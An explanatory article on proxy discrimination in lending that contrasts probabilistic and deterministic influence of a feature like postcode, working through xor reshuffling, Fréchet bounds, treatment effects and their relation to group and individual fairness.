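# Probabilistic and deterministic influence of a feature on decisions, and what each has to do with group and individual fairness

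## What does it mean for a feature to influence a decision?

In research on algorithmic fairness, a feature influences a decision if changing that feature, and nothing else, can change the result. A feature is a recorded fact about a person that a decision rule can use, such as income, sex or postcode. People ask about influence when they suspect that a bank, an employer or a parole board is using a feature it shouldn't. When chance affects the decision, "change the result" can mean two things. Changing the feature can change the probability of an outcome for people who are otherwise the same, or it can change the outcome of a particular case with the random factors in that case held fixed. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Michael Carl Tschantz (2022) called the first probabilistic influence and the second deterministic influence. He added in passing that probabilistic influence seemed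 to go with fairness between groups, and deterministic influence with fairness between individuals.

### A lender, three facts and a draw

Suppose a lender in a city divided by a river records each applicant's income, repayment record and postcode. Every postcode lies either north or south of the river. Many applications are easy to decide. An applicant with a high income and a clean record gets the loan, and one with a low income and several defaults does not. Applicants in between are all acceptable risks, but the lender has money for only about half of them. For each of these applicants, a computer draws a number between 0 and 1, which helps decide whether they get a loan.

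Write P for the feature under scrutiny, here the postcode, and X′ for all the other recorded features together, here income and repayment record. The random term R is whatever settles the outcome once the features are fixed. The decision rule m is a function that turns the three into an outcome:

outcome = m(X′, P, R)

Lowercase letters stand for particular values, so m(x′, north, 0.3) is the outcome for someone with other features x′, a northern postcode and a draw of 0.3. People who match on every recorded feature except P form a cell. For example, all applicants who earn between 30,000 and 35,000 a year and have missed exactly one payment belong to one cell, whichever side of the river they live on.

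R can also stand for unrecorded information that a person uses to decide. Suppose that, instead of using the draw, a loan officer phones the applicants in the middle band and decides by how well they explain the missed payment, but nobody writes the explanation down. To anyone who has only the lender's records, these decisions look random.

### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which decisions are not supposed to depend. For American lenders, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) repeats the list set by statute: race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of one's rights under consumer credit law. Age is the only one of these that a statistical credit score may use as a variable, and the score may not count an elderly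 applicant's age against them.

Removing race as a feature has little effect on decisions if another feature carries the same information. That other feature is called a proxy. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose system learns from twenty years of loan data that people in postal code F-67075 often default. The data doesn't include skin colour, but if the postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing loans to people who live there harms people of that origin. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on detecting proxies in lending models, gives surnames and occupations as other examples of proxies.

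A borrower's university can work the same way. In one experiment in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), language models set interest rates from a credit score and the name of the borrower's university. Large average gaps in the rates remained even though the prompt no longer mentioned race. In a similar real case, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025) alleged in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* that the lender Earnest had used the average loan default rate of particular colleges in its underwriting model, and that the model penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest settled and agreed to drop the variable.

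Researchers disagree about how strictly to define "proxy." *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) requires that the proxy and the protected attribute predict each other, so a perfect proxy for race is one where each can be inferred exactly from the other. The paper rejects one-way prediction because a large enough set of inputs will together predict almost any protected attribute, and most machine-learned models would then count as using a proxy. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) instead requires that the protected attribute be one of the proxy's causes, as it may be for a name or the language a family speaks at home. Tschantz doubts that a proxy has to be caused by what it stands for. An employer who wants staff with low healthcare costs could ask who is willing to gather shopping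 carts. Willingness would work as a proxy for low costs because good health contributes to both, even though neither causes the other.

Another of Tschantz's distinctions, between correlation and use, matters more here. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" is a claim about correlation, and it can be true even if a lender ignores zip codes. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" is a causal claim about how the model produces its scores. Definitions of influence are attempts to specify exactly what this causal use is, and they apply to any feature, protected or not.

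### Influence when nothing is left to chance

Datta and colleagues supplied the definition from which Tschantz started. They assumed deterministic rules, so R drops out and the outcome is simply m(X′, P). P has influence if and only if there are values x′, p and p′ such that

m(x′, p) ≠ m(x′, p′)

A feature P influences a decision if changing P alone changes the output in at least one case. For example, region influences a loan decision if a northern applicant gets the loan and a southern applicant with the same income and repayment record does not. Ruling out influence requires checking every combination of income and repayment record.

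A feature passes this test if changing it alters the decision for just one combination of the other features, even one that no applicant has ever had. Postcode passes, for example, if a rule uses it only for millionaires with three defaults. Datta and colleagues thought the test too sensitive for practical purposes and added a measure of degree. It is how often the output changes when a random person's value for the feature is replaced with another random person's.

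Influence also differs from correlation with race, as two of Datta and colleagues' imaginary banks show. The first lends only in two postcodes, one mostly white and the other mostly black. Postcode influences its decisions, but Datta and colleagues regard the practice as benign because the choice of postcodes has no association with race. The second bank favours white postcodes and hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would be less likely to accept. Comparing loan offers by race would not distinguish the two banks, because offers are uncorrelated with race at both, even though a proxy for race drives the second bank's decisions. Datta and colleagues distinguish them by searching inside the program for a step whose result both predicts race and influences the output.

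### Two ways to handle the draw

When the decision also depends on the random draw R, the same application, submitted twice, may succeed once and fail once. If a northern applicant gets a loan and a southern applicant from the same cell does not, the postcode may have had no influence, because the two had different draws. Two obvious ways to make the comparison fair are to hold the draw fixed or to average over it. Tschantz derives one generalisation of the 2017 definition from each.

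Holding it fixed gives deterministic influence. P has deterministic influence if, for some x′, r, p and p′,

m(x′, p, r) ≠ m(x′, p′, r)

In words, changing the postcode changes the outcome for at least one combination of a draw and values of the other features, with both held fixed. This is the 2017 definition with R added as another input to hold fixed.

Averaging gives probabilistic influence. P has probabilistic influence if, for some outcome y and some x′, p and p′,

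Pr(outcome = y | do(p, x′)) ≠ Pr(outcome = y | do(p′, x′))

This means that in at least one cell, changing the postcode changes the probability of some outcome, where the probability is taken over the possible values of R.

The "do" comes from the theory of causation and distinguishes giving people a feature from finding people who already have it. Suppose southern applicants tend to have lower incomes. The approval rate among southerners, Pr(approved | P = south), will then be low partly because of income. Now suppose a clerk changes the postcode on every form to a southern one and leaves the rest of the form alone. The approval rate after that is Pr(approved | do(P = south)), which does not depend on the link between postcode and income. Kilbertus and colleagues describe the operation as replacing whatever normally determines P with a constant, so that P no longer depends on its causes.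 They also point out that such interventions are hard even to imagine for race or gender, and more manageable for a proxy such as a name. Measuring the influence of an input on a rule only requires changing an entry in a field, not working out how an applicant's life would have gone on the other side of the river.

When every recorded input is fixed, as in the formula above, finding a postcode and setting it give the same probability, because the postcode can't be a clue to income when income is already given. This assumes, as Tschantz does, that the random term R is independent of the other inputs. A computer's random draw easily satisfies this assumption, but it may fail if R stands for unrecorded traits of the applicants. For example, southerners in the cell might give less convincing explanations on the telephone, which would lower their approval rate even under a rule that doesn't use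 postcodes.

Tschantz's summary table could mislead readers because it puts the variables in both formulas under the heading "For any", while his text correctly uses "there exists". Here "for any" has to mean "for at least one". If it meant "for every", the two sides would have to differ even when p and p′ were the same value, which is impossible, so no feature would ever influence anything.

Region has a probabilistic influence if, for example, the lender approves northerners in the cell of applicants with one missed payment when their draw is below 0.6, but southerners in that cell only when their draw is below 0.5. Each northerner in the cell then has a 60% chance of getting a loan, and each southerner has a 50% chance.

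| Draw (R) | Northern postcode | Southern postcode |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | approved | approved |
| from 0.5 to just under 0.6 | approved | refused |
| 0.6 or above | refused | refused |

The odds of each decision differ by postcode, so the postcode has probabilistic influence. It also has deterministic influence, because when the random draw is 0.55, the postcode alone determines the decision, although it makes no difference for nine applicants in ten.

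Probabilistic influence implies deterministic influence. If changing P never changed the outcome at any draw, northern and southern applicants in a cell would get the same result at every draw, so their probabilities of each outcome would be equal. The converse is false, because a rule that combines P with a coin toss can change individual outcomes without changing their probabilities. If the rule uses no randomness, the two notions coincide, because every probability is 0 or 1 and the probabilities differ exactly when the outcomes do.

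Both definitions hold X′ fixed, so they miss any effect that P has through the other features. Suppose insurance costs more south of the river, and the extra bills cause people to miss loan payments. If a lender's rule uses only the repayment record, postcode has no influence in either sense, though moving south would hurt an applicant's chances. Kilbertus and colleagues use a broader test, which sets P and lets the other features respond. It detects what Tschantz calls a total effect. A feature can also influence the rule but have no total effect, as postcode does if the lender gives southern applicants a bonus that exactly makes up for the missed payments their insurance bills caused. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend this sort of cancellation as a remedy. In their simplest case, living in a place adds a fixed amount to some score X, and the corrected rule has to use P to subtract that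 amount.

### Group fairness, individual fairness and Tschantz's remark

Group fairness is a family of standards that compare rates between groups, usually groups defined by a protected attribute. The simplest is statistical parity. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines it as the requirement that the demographics of those who receive a classification match those of the population as a whole. If women make up 40% of the lender's applicants, they should get 40% of its loans, which means that women and men are approved at the same rate.

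Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand be treated similarly. For a loan, similar would presumably mean similarly likely to repay. Dwork and colleagues express this as a mathematical limit on how differently a rule may treat two people, based on how far apart they are on an agreed measure. They expect that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and they admit that justifying it is among the hardest parts of their approach. They proposed individual fairness partly because statistical parity can hold while particular people fare very badly. A lender could meet its 40% by lending to women who are unlikely to repay, perhaps to make women look like bad borrowers, while turning away women who would have repaid.

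Tschantz connects these two ideas of fairness with his two notions of influence in section 6.1 of his survey of definitions of proxy discrimination. The survey concentrates on empirical relationships between variables more than on moral or legal questions. He presents the connection as an intuition. By definition, P has no probabilistic influence if, among people who look identical on the recorded features, it only switches which people get which outcome and does not change how common each outcome is. Tschantz writes that this suggests the probabilistic notion "aligns more with group fairness" and the deterministic notion more with individual fairness. He gives no proof and does not say which formal standard of either kind he has in mind. He adds that the contrast is "somewhat related" to one in statistics, between the effect of a treatment on one person and its average effect on people who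 share certain characteristics.

The word "group" has two meanings in that sentence. In the first half, it means a cell, which is a set of people who look the same in the data. In the second half, it means the groups that statistical parity compares, such as women and men or different races, each of which is spread over many cells. Five years earlier, Kilbertus and colleagues had chosen the opposite label, "individual proxy discrimination", for a difference in the probability of an outcome between people with the same features and different values of P. Their comparison is nearly Tschantz's probabilistic formula. They note, however, that these people may still differ in unrecorded ways, and that a truly individual comparison would require knowing what would have happened to the same person with a different value of P.

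## How can a feature change who gets what without changing how many?

A feature can do this by changing which draws lead to approval while leaving the share of such draws the same. Tschantz gives a very simple rule of this kind. The feature P and the random term R are each either 0 or 1, R is a fair coin, and

outcome = P xor R

P xor R ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one of P and R is 1, and 0 when they are equal. Suppose the lender uses this rule for applicants in the middle band. Let P be 0 for a northern postcode and 1 for a southern one, R be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and an outcome of 1 mean approval. The rule then approves northerners on heads and southerners on tails. The last column of the table shows the results of a simpler rule, outcome = R, which approves everyone on heads.

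| Postcode | Coin | Outcome = P xor R | Outcome = R |
|---|---|---|---|
| north (0) | tails (0) | refused | refused |
| north (0) | heads (1) | approved | approved |
| south (1) | tails (0) | approved | refused |
| south (1) | heads (1) | refused | approved |

Under the xor rule, every applicant has a 50% chance whichever side of the river they live on, so postcode has no probabilistic influence. But if the coin is held fixed, changing an applicant's postcode always reverses the result, so postcode has the maximum possible deterministic influence. This combination is called reshuffling. The feature changes which members of a cell get an outcome but not how likely the outcome is in that cell.

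"How many" here means the average number. If 100 northerners apply and 53 of their coins land heads, the xor rule approves those 53. If all 100 had lived in the south and the coins had landed the same way, it would have approved the other 47. The expected number of approvals is 50 in both cases.

### The same odds from a rule that ignores the feature

The rule "outcome = R" also gives every applicant a 50% chance, but it doesn't use postcode. Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, uses this pair of rules to show how much a complete list of odds can leave undetermined. The two rules give the same odds whether people observe the input or set it by hand. They differ only on what would have happened in a particular case if the input had been different and the noise the same. Emadi then combines m such pairs of input and output, each of which may follow either rule, to get 2 to the power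 m different systems with identical odds under every intervention. A lender with twenty cells, each with a 50% approval rate, could choose between the two rules separately in each cell, which makes just over a million possible policies with the same odds.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) borrows a version of the example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In two games, a player bets on a fair coin. In the first, the player wins if the guess matches the coin. In the second, the player wins on heads, whatever the guess. The chance of winning is one half in both games, and the guess doesn't change it. But a player who loses the first game would have won with the other guess, while a player who loses the second would have lost with either guess.

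More generally, P has no probabilistic influence exactly when some rule with the same odds ignores P. One half of this is immediate. If a rule that ignores P gives the same odds as m in every cell and for every value of P, then m's odds cannot vary with P. For the other half, suppose that m's odds don't vary with P. Pick any value of P, say north, and process every application as though it were northern:

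m*(x′, R) = m(x′, north, R)

The new rule m* ignores the real postcode. In each cell, it gives everyone the odds that m gives northerners, which by assumption are also the odds that m gives southerners. Applying this recipe to the xor rule produces "outcome = R". Starting from south instead produces the rule that approves everyone on tails, which also ignores postcode and has 50% odds.

So if a feature has no probabilistic influence, the lender could stop using it without changing anyone's chances. A lender could also add reshuffling to a rule that had none. Suppose the computer draws a number R between 0 and 1 for each applicant, with all values equally likely, and approves those in a particular cell whose draw is below 0.1. If the program replaces R with 1 − R for southerners, they need a draw above 0.9 instead. Their chance is still 10%, but postcode now has deterministic influence. This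 works in any cell where the chance of approval is strictly between 0 and 1. Where the chance is 0 or 1, reshuffling has no effect because every draw gives the same result, apart from draws with probability 0.

### Why probabilistic influence implies deterministic influence

Odds can differ only if outcomes differ on some draws, and the size of the gap in the odds sets a minimum for how often they do. Take one cell x′, two postcodes p and p′, and an outcome y. Draws on which both postcodes lead to the same outcome add equally to the probability of y under p and under p′. Any gap between the two probabilities must therefore come from the other draws, and it can be no larger than their total probability:

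|Pr(m(x′, p, R) = y) − Pr(m(x′, p′, R) = y)| ≤ Pr(m(x′, p, R) ≠ m(x′, p′, R))

This requires R to be independent of the other inputs, so that the draws have the same distribution under both postcodes. For the xor rule, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, so the converse is false.

The deterministic definition requires only that P matters on some draw, even one with probability zero. If a rule ignores postcode except when a continuous draw equals exactly 0.5, postcode would still count as having deterministic influence. The share of draws on which P matters is therefore more informative than a yes or no.

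### How many outcomes can switch?

The odds limit how large that share can be. Within one cell, let a be the chance of approval with a northern postcode and b the chance with a southern one. Let t be the share of draws that lead to approval under both. The shares of the other kinds of draw follow by subtraction:

| | Approved if southern | Refused if southern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved if northern | t | a − t | a |
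| Refused if northern | b − t | 1 − a − b + t | 1 − a |
| Total | b | 1 − b | 1 |

Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, analyse medical trials with the same table. The four entries are patients who recover with or without the treatment, those it hurts, those it helps, and those who never recover. A trial can show the totals a and b but not t.

Postcode matters on the draws in two of the entries, those where one postcode leads to approval and the other to refusal. Their combined share is

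(a − t) + (b − t) = a + b − 2t

*Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) derives a formula of the same form for the probability that an outcome "would have flipped" had its cause been different. In that formula too, one free number can vary without changing any of the odds.

No entry in the table can be negative, and this confines t. It can't exceed a or b, and it can't be less than 0 or less than a + b − 1. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. Putting the largest and smallest values of t into the formula gives the range for the share of draws on which postcode matters:

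|a − b| ≤ share ≤ min(a + b, 2 − a − b)

The table below shows the results for the lender with three pairs of chances. The middle column assumes that the northern and southern outcomes are independent, so t = ab.

| Chance of approval, north / south | Smallest share that can switch | Share if independent | Largest share that can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% / 10% | 0% | 18% | 20% |
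| 60% / 50% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

In the 50/50 cell, changing the postcode changes the outcome for none of the draws under the rule "outcome = R" and for all of them under the xor rule, which are the two ends of the possible range. In the 10/10 cell, it can change the outcome for at most a fifth of the draws, because only a tenth lead to approval under each postcode. The same limit applies to a cell where 90% of people are approved under both postcodes, since only a tenth are refused under each. When the chance of approval is the same under both postcodes, the largest possible share of changed outcomes is twice the probability of the rarer outcome.

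The 60/50 cell combines probabilistic influence with a possible reshuffle. Under the lender's original thresholds, postcode matters on only 10% of draws. Suppose southerners instead need a draw of 0.5 or above, while northerners still need one below 0.6. Southerners still have a 50% chance, but the two groups' winning draws now overlap only between 0.5 and 0.6, so postcode decides the other 90% of cases. On 50% of draws, an applicant would get the loan with a northern postcode but not with a southern one, and on 40% the reverse is true. The difference between those figures is the 10-point gap in the odds, and it equals a − b however the winning draws are arranged.

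Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, starts with a similar puzzle about websites. If half of users click under the old design and half click under the new one, the change might affect nobody, or it might make everyone who clicked stop and everyone else start. Kallus derives limits on the share of people who would do worse after a change by applying the Fréchet bounds within each cell and averaging over the cells. For a move from north to south, this share lies between the average of max(a − b, 0) and the average of min(a, 1 − b).

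More detailed records can narrow the range. Suppose approval rates are 50% on both sides of the river and the lender's records put everyone in a single cell. Every applicant's outcome could then switch between the two sides. If better records divide the applicants into two equal cells, one with a 90% chance of approval on both sides and one with 10%, at most 20% of outcomes can switch in each cell, and therefore overall. Kallus proves that the odds determine the share harmed only if, in practically every cell where the policy changes anything, one of the two options always produces the same outcome. Otherwise, no amount of data on outcomes alone can determine that share.

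### Coupling and total variation distance

The odds of each of two random quantities don't determine how the two occur together. In probability theory, a coupling is a way of producing both together that keeps the odds of each unchanged. For example, one could toss two fair coins separately, or toss one and set the other to the same face or to the opposite face. Each coin shows heads half the time in all three cases, but the coins match half the time when tossed separately, always when the second is set to the same face, and never when it is set to the opposite face.

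An applicant's outcome with a northern postcode and their outcome with a southern one both depend on the same R, so the decision rule couples them. Probabilistic influence depends only on the odds of each outcome, while deterministic influence also depends on this coupling. If the winning draws for both postcodes start from the same end of the scale, as in the lender's original 60/50 rule, Zhang and Richardson would call the two outcomes perfectly positively dependent, and postcode changes the decision as rarely as the odds allow. If they start from opposite ends, the outcomes are perfectly negatively dependent, and postcode changes the decision as often as the odds allow.

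*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) treats the choice of coupling as the place where assumptions about "what would have happened" enter a causal model, and it raises the question of whether every coupling can come from such a model. For a yes-or-no decision with a draw between 0 and 1, every coupling can. The lender can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into four stretches with the lengths t, a − t, b − t and 1 − a − b + t from the table above. It then approves everyone if the draw falls in the first stretch, only northerners in the second, only southerners in the third and nobody in the fourth. This works for any permitted t, so the lender could program a rule that produces any share between the two limits.

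The lower limit also has a name. The total variation distance between two sets of odds is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. For approval and refusal it is simply |a − b|. With more than two outcomes, an event can combine several of them. Suppose a cell has three possible results:

| Result | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Full loan | 50% | 40% |
| Smaller loan | 30% | 30% |
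| Refusal | 20% | 30% |

The total variation distance is 10 percentage points, the gap for both "full loan" and "refusal". It is also the smallest share of draws on which postcode can change the result. The northern and southern results can both be "full loan" on at most 40% of draws, both "smaller loan" on at most 30% and both "refusal" on at most 20%. They must therefore differ on at least 10% of draws, and a suitable coupling makes them differ on exactly 10%.

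At the other extreme, Zhang and Richardson's bounds for outcomes with more than two values imply that northerners and southerners must get the same result on some draws only if the two regions' probabilities of one outcome add up to more than 100%. Here the sums are 90%, 60% and 50%, so a rule could give them different results on every draw. Additional outcomes thus leave more room for reshuffling. If all three results had a probability of one third in both regions, changing the postcode could turn full loans into smaller ones, smaller loans into refusals and refusals into full loans, without changing the probability of any result.

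### A machine's draw or a person's trait

The mathematics above holds whatever R stands for, but its interpretation depends on what R is. Tschantz takes R to be randomness that the decision rule uses, such as a number the lender's computer draws. Holding R fixed then means running the program again with the same number. The number is drawn for the application and carries no information about the applicant. A southerner whom the xor rule refuses on heads could apply again next month and get tails. Over many applications, she would be approved half the time, as she would if she lived in the north.

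On this reading, a feature can gain deterministic influence through a technical detail that nobody intended. Programs often produce "random" numbers by scrambling some input with a secret key. Suppose the lender's program scrambles the whole application form, including the postcode, and approves everyone in the cell whose scrambled number is below 0.5. If R is the secret key and is held fixed, changing the postcode gives a different scrambled number, like a fresh draw, so half of all outcomes would switch. Correcting a spelling mistake in the street name would have the same effect. Scrambling only an application number that doesn't depend on the postcode would remove the postcode's influence without changing anyone's odds.

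R can also stand for an unrecorded trait of the applicant, as it does when the loan officer phones people in the middle band. Suppose that on each side of the river half of them argue their case and half apologise, and that the officer approves northerners who argue and southerners who apologise. In the lender's records, this looks the same as the xor rule with a coin, because half the applicants in the band are approved on each side. But a southerner who argues will be refused again next month if her manner hasn't changed, and by every officer who thinks the same way. With a northern postcode, she would have got the loan each time.

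If the lender began to record how applicants speak, that trait would move into X′ and the cell would split in two. Among applicants who argue, northerners would have a 100% chance and southerners none. The officer's behaviour would not have changed, but postcode would now have the strongest possible probabilistic influence. Whether a feature has probabilistic influence therefore depends on which other traits are recorded. Deterministic influence does not change when a trait merely moves from R into X′, because the comparison holds the trait fixed either way.

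A medical example in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) shows that when R is a personal trait, treatments with equal odds of recovery can differ greatly in the harm they do. Half of the patients with some disease would recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover on their own, so 80% recover in total. Treatment 2 also has an 80% recovery rate, but it kills the other 20% through an allergy that doctors can't foresee. The paper assumes that the hidden factors are independent, so 10% of patients both have the allergy and would have recovered untreated. Treatment 2 kills these patients, while treatment 1 leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would.

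Under the same assumptions, 64% of patients (80% of 80%) would recover with either treatment, 16% only with treatment 1, 16% only with treatment 2, and 4% with neither. The choice of treatment therefore determines the outcome for 32% of patients. The equal recovery rates alone would allow any share from 0 to 40%. It is a separate question whether it matters morally that a choice like this, or a postcode, leads to different outcomes for people who look alike.

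### Individual effects and average effects

Tschantz likens his contrast to the statistical one between individual treatment effects and conditional average treatment effects. An individual treatment effect is the difference between what one person would get with a treatment and without it. A conditional average treatment effect is the average of these differences among people with the same recorded features. If the "treatment" is a southern postcode and approval counts as 1, the individual effect is 1 for someone who gains a loan, −1 for someone who loses one and 0 for everyone else. The average effect in a cell is b − a. Under the xor rule, every individual effect is 1 or −1 and the average is 0, whereas under "outcome = R" every individual effect is 0.

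Two standard null hypotheses in statistics, described by Zhang and Richardson, differ in the same way. Fisher's is that a treatment has no effect on any individual, and Neyman's is that its average effect is zero. The xor rule satisfies Neyman's hypothesis and violates Fisher's. Zhang and Richardson also simulate a trial with 50,000 patients, in which the treatment cures 3%, hurts 1% and makes no difference to the other 96%. About 1.04% of untreated patients recover, against 3.03% of treated ones. The trial is large enough to show clearly that the average effect is above zero, but by the upper limit on switched outcomes, the treatment can have made a difference to at most 1.04% + 3.03%, or about 4%, of patients.

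Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, gives a model in which the average hides almost everything about the individuals. Each person has a recorded trait x and an unrecorded trait z, and the effect of the treatment on that person is

individual effect = 1 + x + z

Both traits follow bell curves with a mean of 0. The variance of x is 1 and the variance of z is 9, so their standard deviations are 1 and 3. Let ρ be the correlation between them. Among people with a given x, the average value of z is 3ρx, so

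average effect given x = 1 + x + 3ρx = 1 + x(1 + 3ρ)

If ρ = −1/3, the term in brackets is zero and the average effect is 1 for every value of x. Someone with access only to the recorded trait would conclude that the treatment helps all kinds of people equally. The individual effects, however, have a variance of

Var(x + z) = 1 + 9 + 2 × (−1/3) × 1 × 3 = 8

The standard deviation is the square root of 8, about 2.83. An effect of zero is about 0.35 standard deviations (1/2.83) below the mean. About 36% of a bell curve lies below that point, so the treatment makes more than a third of people worse off. This is also true within each cell, because once x is fixed, only z varies, and its remaining variance is 9 × (1 − 1/9), which is again 8.

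Vegetabile ran simulations with a correlation of −0.3, close to the value that makes the average constant. A regression that left out z estimated the average effects accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.013, while the true individual effects varied widely around them. Vegetabile complains that researchers increasingly call such averages "individual" effects. The average effect for people with the same recorded features may not even have the same sign as the effect on a particular person among them.

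The average effect also depends on which features one uses to group people. In another of Vegetabile's examples, the individual effect is 1 + x₁² − x₂² + z², where the three traits are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Grouping people by x₁ gives an average effect of x₁² + 1, which grows as x₁ moves away from zero. Grouping them by x₂ gives an equally correct average for the same treatment, 3 − x₂², which shrinks as x₂ moves away from zero and eventually becomes negative.

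For yes-or-no decisions, the statistical pair closely matches Tschantz's pair. P has deterministic influence if it has a nonzero individual effect for some value of R, and probabilistic influence if its average effect is nonzero in some cell. For other outcomes, P can have probabilistic influence even if its average effect is zero in every cell. Suppose every northerner in a cell pays 6% interest, while a coin toss decides whether each southerner pays 4% or 8%. The average effect of postcode is zero, but postcode has probabilistic influence because it changes the probability of paying 8% from zero to one half.

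### Causal irrelevance

In 1997, David Galles and Judea Pearl defined two ways in which one variable can be causally irrelevant to another, one deterministic and one probabilistic. Tschantz notes that deterministic and probabilistic influence are related to the negations of the corresponding kinds of irrelevance.

Bonet (2001), in *A Calculus for Causal Relevance*, builds a logic for questions of the form "if Z is fixed, would changing X alter Y?" Let u stand for all the background conditions that a causal model does not explain, and let [x, z, w]Y(u) be the value that Y takes under those conditions when someone sets X to x, Z to z and a further set of variables W to w. In Bonet's definition, X has no influence on Y once Z is fixed if and only if

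[x, z, w]Y(u) = [x′, z, w]Y(u)

for all values x, x′, z and w, every choice of W, and every u. In the lender's case, X is the postcode, Y is the decision, Z is the set of all other recorded features and u is the draw. (The x′ here is a second value of X.) The definition then requires that changing the postcode never change the decision on any draw. If it fails, the postcode has deterministic influence.

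In the probabilistic version, X is irrelevant to Y given Z if, with Z held at any value, intervening on X does not change the probability of any value of Y. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) restates this definition of probabilistic irrelevance from Galles and Pearl.

A feature can be probabilistically irrelevant to each of two decisions but not to the pair. Suppose the lender uses a single coin toss to decide on both a loan and a credit card. The loan follows the rule "outcome = R" and the card follows the xor rule, so northerners get both or neither, and southerners get exactly one. Everyone has a 50% chance of the loan and a 50% chance of the card, so postcode is probabilistically irrelevant to each decision. But it affects the chance of getting both, which is 50% in the north and zero in the south. This can't happen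 with deterministic irrelevance, because if changing the postcode alters neither decision on any draw, it can't alter the combination either.

Galles and Pearl introduced a condition called stability, which excludes reshuffling. As Vashishtha and colleagues restate it, an irrelevance is stable if it holds under every possible probability distribution over the model. The irrelevance of postcode under the xor rule is not stable, because it holds only if the coin is exactly fair. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, northerners have a 60% chance and southerners 40%. Any other reshuffle fails the condition too, because postcode must change the outcome on some draw, and a distribution that made this draw certain would give one region a 100% chance of that outcome and the other region none. So in a stable model, a feature without probabilistic influence has no deterministic influence either.

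How plausible stability is depends on what R stands for. A programmer can make a computer's draw as even as the xor rule requires. When R is a personal trait, it would balance exactly only by coincidence or deliberate tuning. If 60% of the loan officer's applicants on each side of the river argued and 40% apologised, the officer's double standard would favour the north by 20 percentage points instead of only changing who gets the loans.

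## Does the probabilistic notion match group fairness?

The probabilistic notion closely matches the kind of group fairness that compares approval rates among people with the same income and repayment record, but it matches statistical parity only loosely. If postcode has no probabilistic influence, northerners and southerners with the same income and repayment record have the same chance of a loan. When there are many such applicants and each gets a separate draw, the share approved in each group will be close to that chance, so the lender will approve about the same share of both groups.

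This equality within cells is called conditional demographic parity, which *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) defines as the requirement that, among people who share certain legitimate features, a model's output be independent of the sensitive one. "Demographic parity" is another name for statistical parity, which ignores the other features. If the legitimate features are all of X′, conditional parity holds whenever P has no probabilistic influence. Conversely, if conditional parity holds, P has no probabilistic influence in any cell that contains both northerners and southerners. The definition of influence also covers cells that contain only one of these groups, so P could still have influence there.

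*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) adds that an algorithm can satisfy conditional parity only if it doesn't classify people by the sensitive trait. This is true of rules without a random draw, but not of the xor rule, which uses postcode in every decision and still gives everyone in the cell a 50% chance.

### Equal chances in every cell, unequal rates overall

Statistical parity compares whole groups. A group's overall rate is an average over cells:

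overall rate for p = sum over all x′ of (share of group p in cell x′) × (chance of approval for p in cell x′)

Probabilistic influence concerns only the second factor. The first factor describes who the applicants are, and it can produce a gap even if P contributes nothing to it.

Suppose a lender approves only high earners, who make up 80% of northerners and 40% of southerners. Postcode has no influence in either sense, because changing it never changes a decision or its odds. Yet the lender approves northerners at twice the rate of southerners.

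Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022), in *How Biased are Your Features?*, simulated a rule that decides who is eligible for health insurance. The rule uses fitness and income, which both vary with age, but not age itself. It approved 69.5% of young people and 16.5% of the elderly. They then lowered the income that less fit applicants needed from 0.69 to 0.55 on their scale. Elderly people in the simulation tended to be less fit but to earn more, and the new rule approved 70.7% of the young and 70.6% of the elderly. Age had no influence under either rule, so a test for influence would not distinguish the first rule's gap of 53 points from the second's gap of 0.1.

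The two comparisons can even point in opposite directions. In a famous set of admissions data from Berkeley, as Kilbertus and colleagues recount, the college as a whole admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) notes that demographic parity falls prey to it here. (Department is a coarse way to form cells, since it leaves out grades, so these rates don't settle how sex influenced the decisions.)

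If both groups are distributed across the cells in the same proportions, the first factor in the formula is the same for both, so the absence of probabilistic influence does guarantee statistical parity.

### Equal rates overall, unequal chances in the cells

Even then, parity doesn't guarantee the absence of influence. Suppose half the applicants on each side of the river have a clean record and half have one missed payment:

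| | Clean record | One missed payment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern postcode | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Southern postcode | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Postcode changes the probability by 20 percentage points in both cells. The differences cancel in the total, so statistical parity holds exactly. An employer with figures like these might cite the equal totals, an argument American lawyers call a bottom-line defence.

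The cancellation, and therefore parity, also depends on who applies. If 60% of applicants on each side had a clean record, the lender would approve 54% of northerners and still 50% of southerners under the same rule, so parity would be gone. The influence of postcode would not change, because it depends only on the rule.

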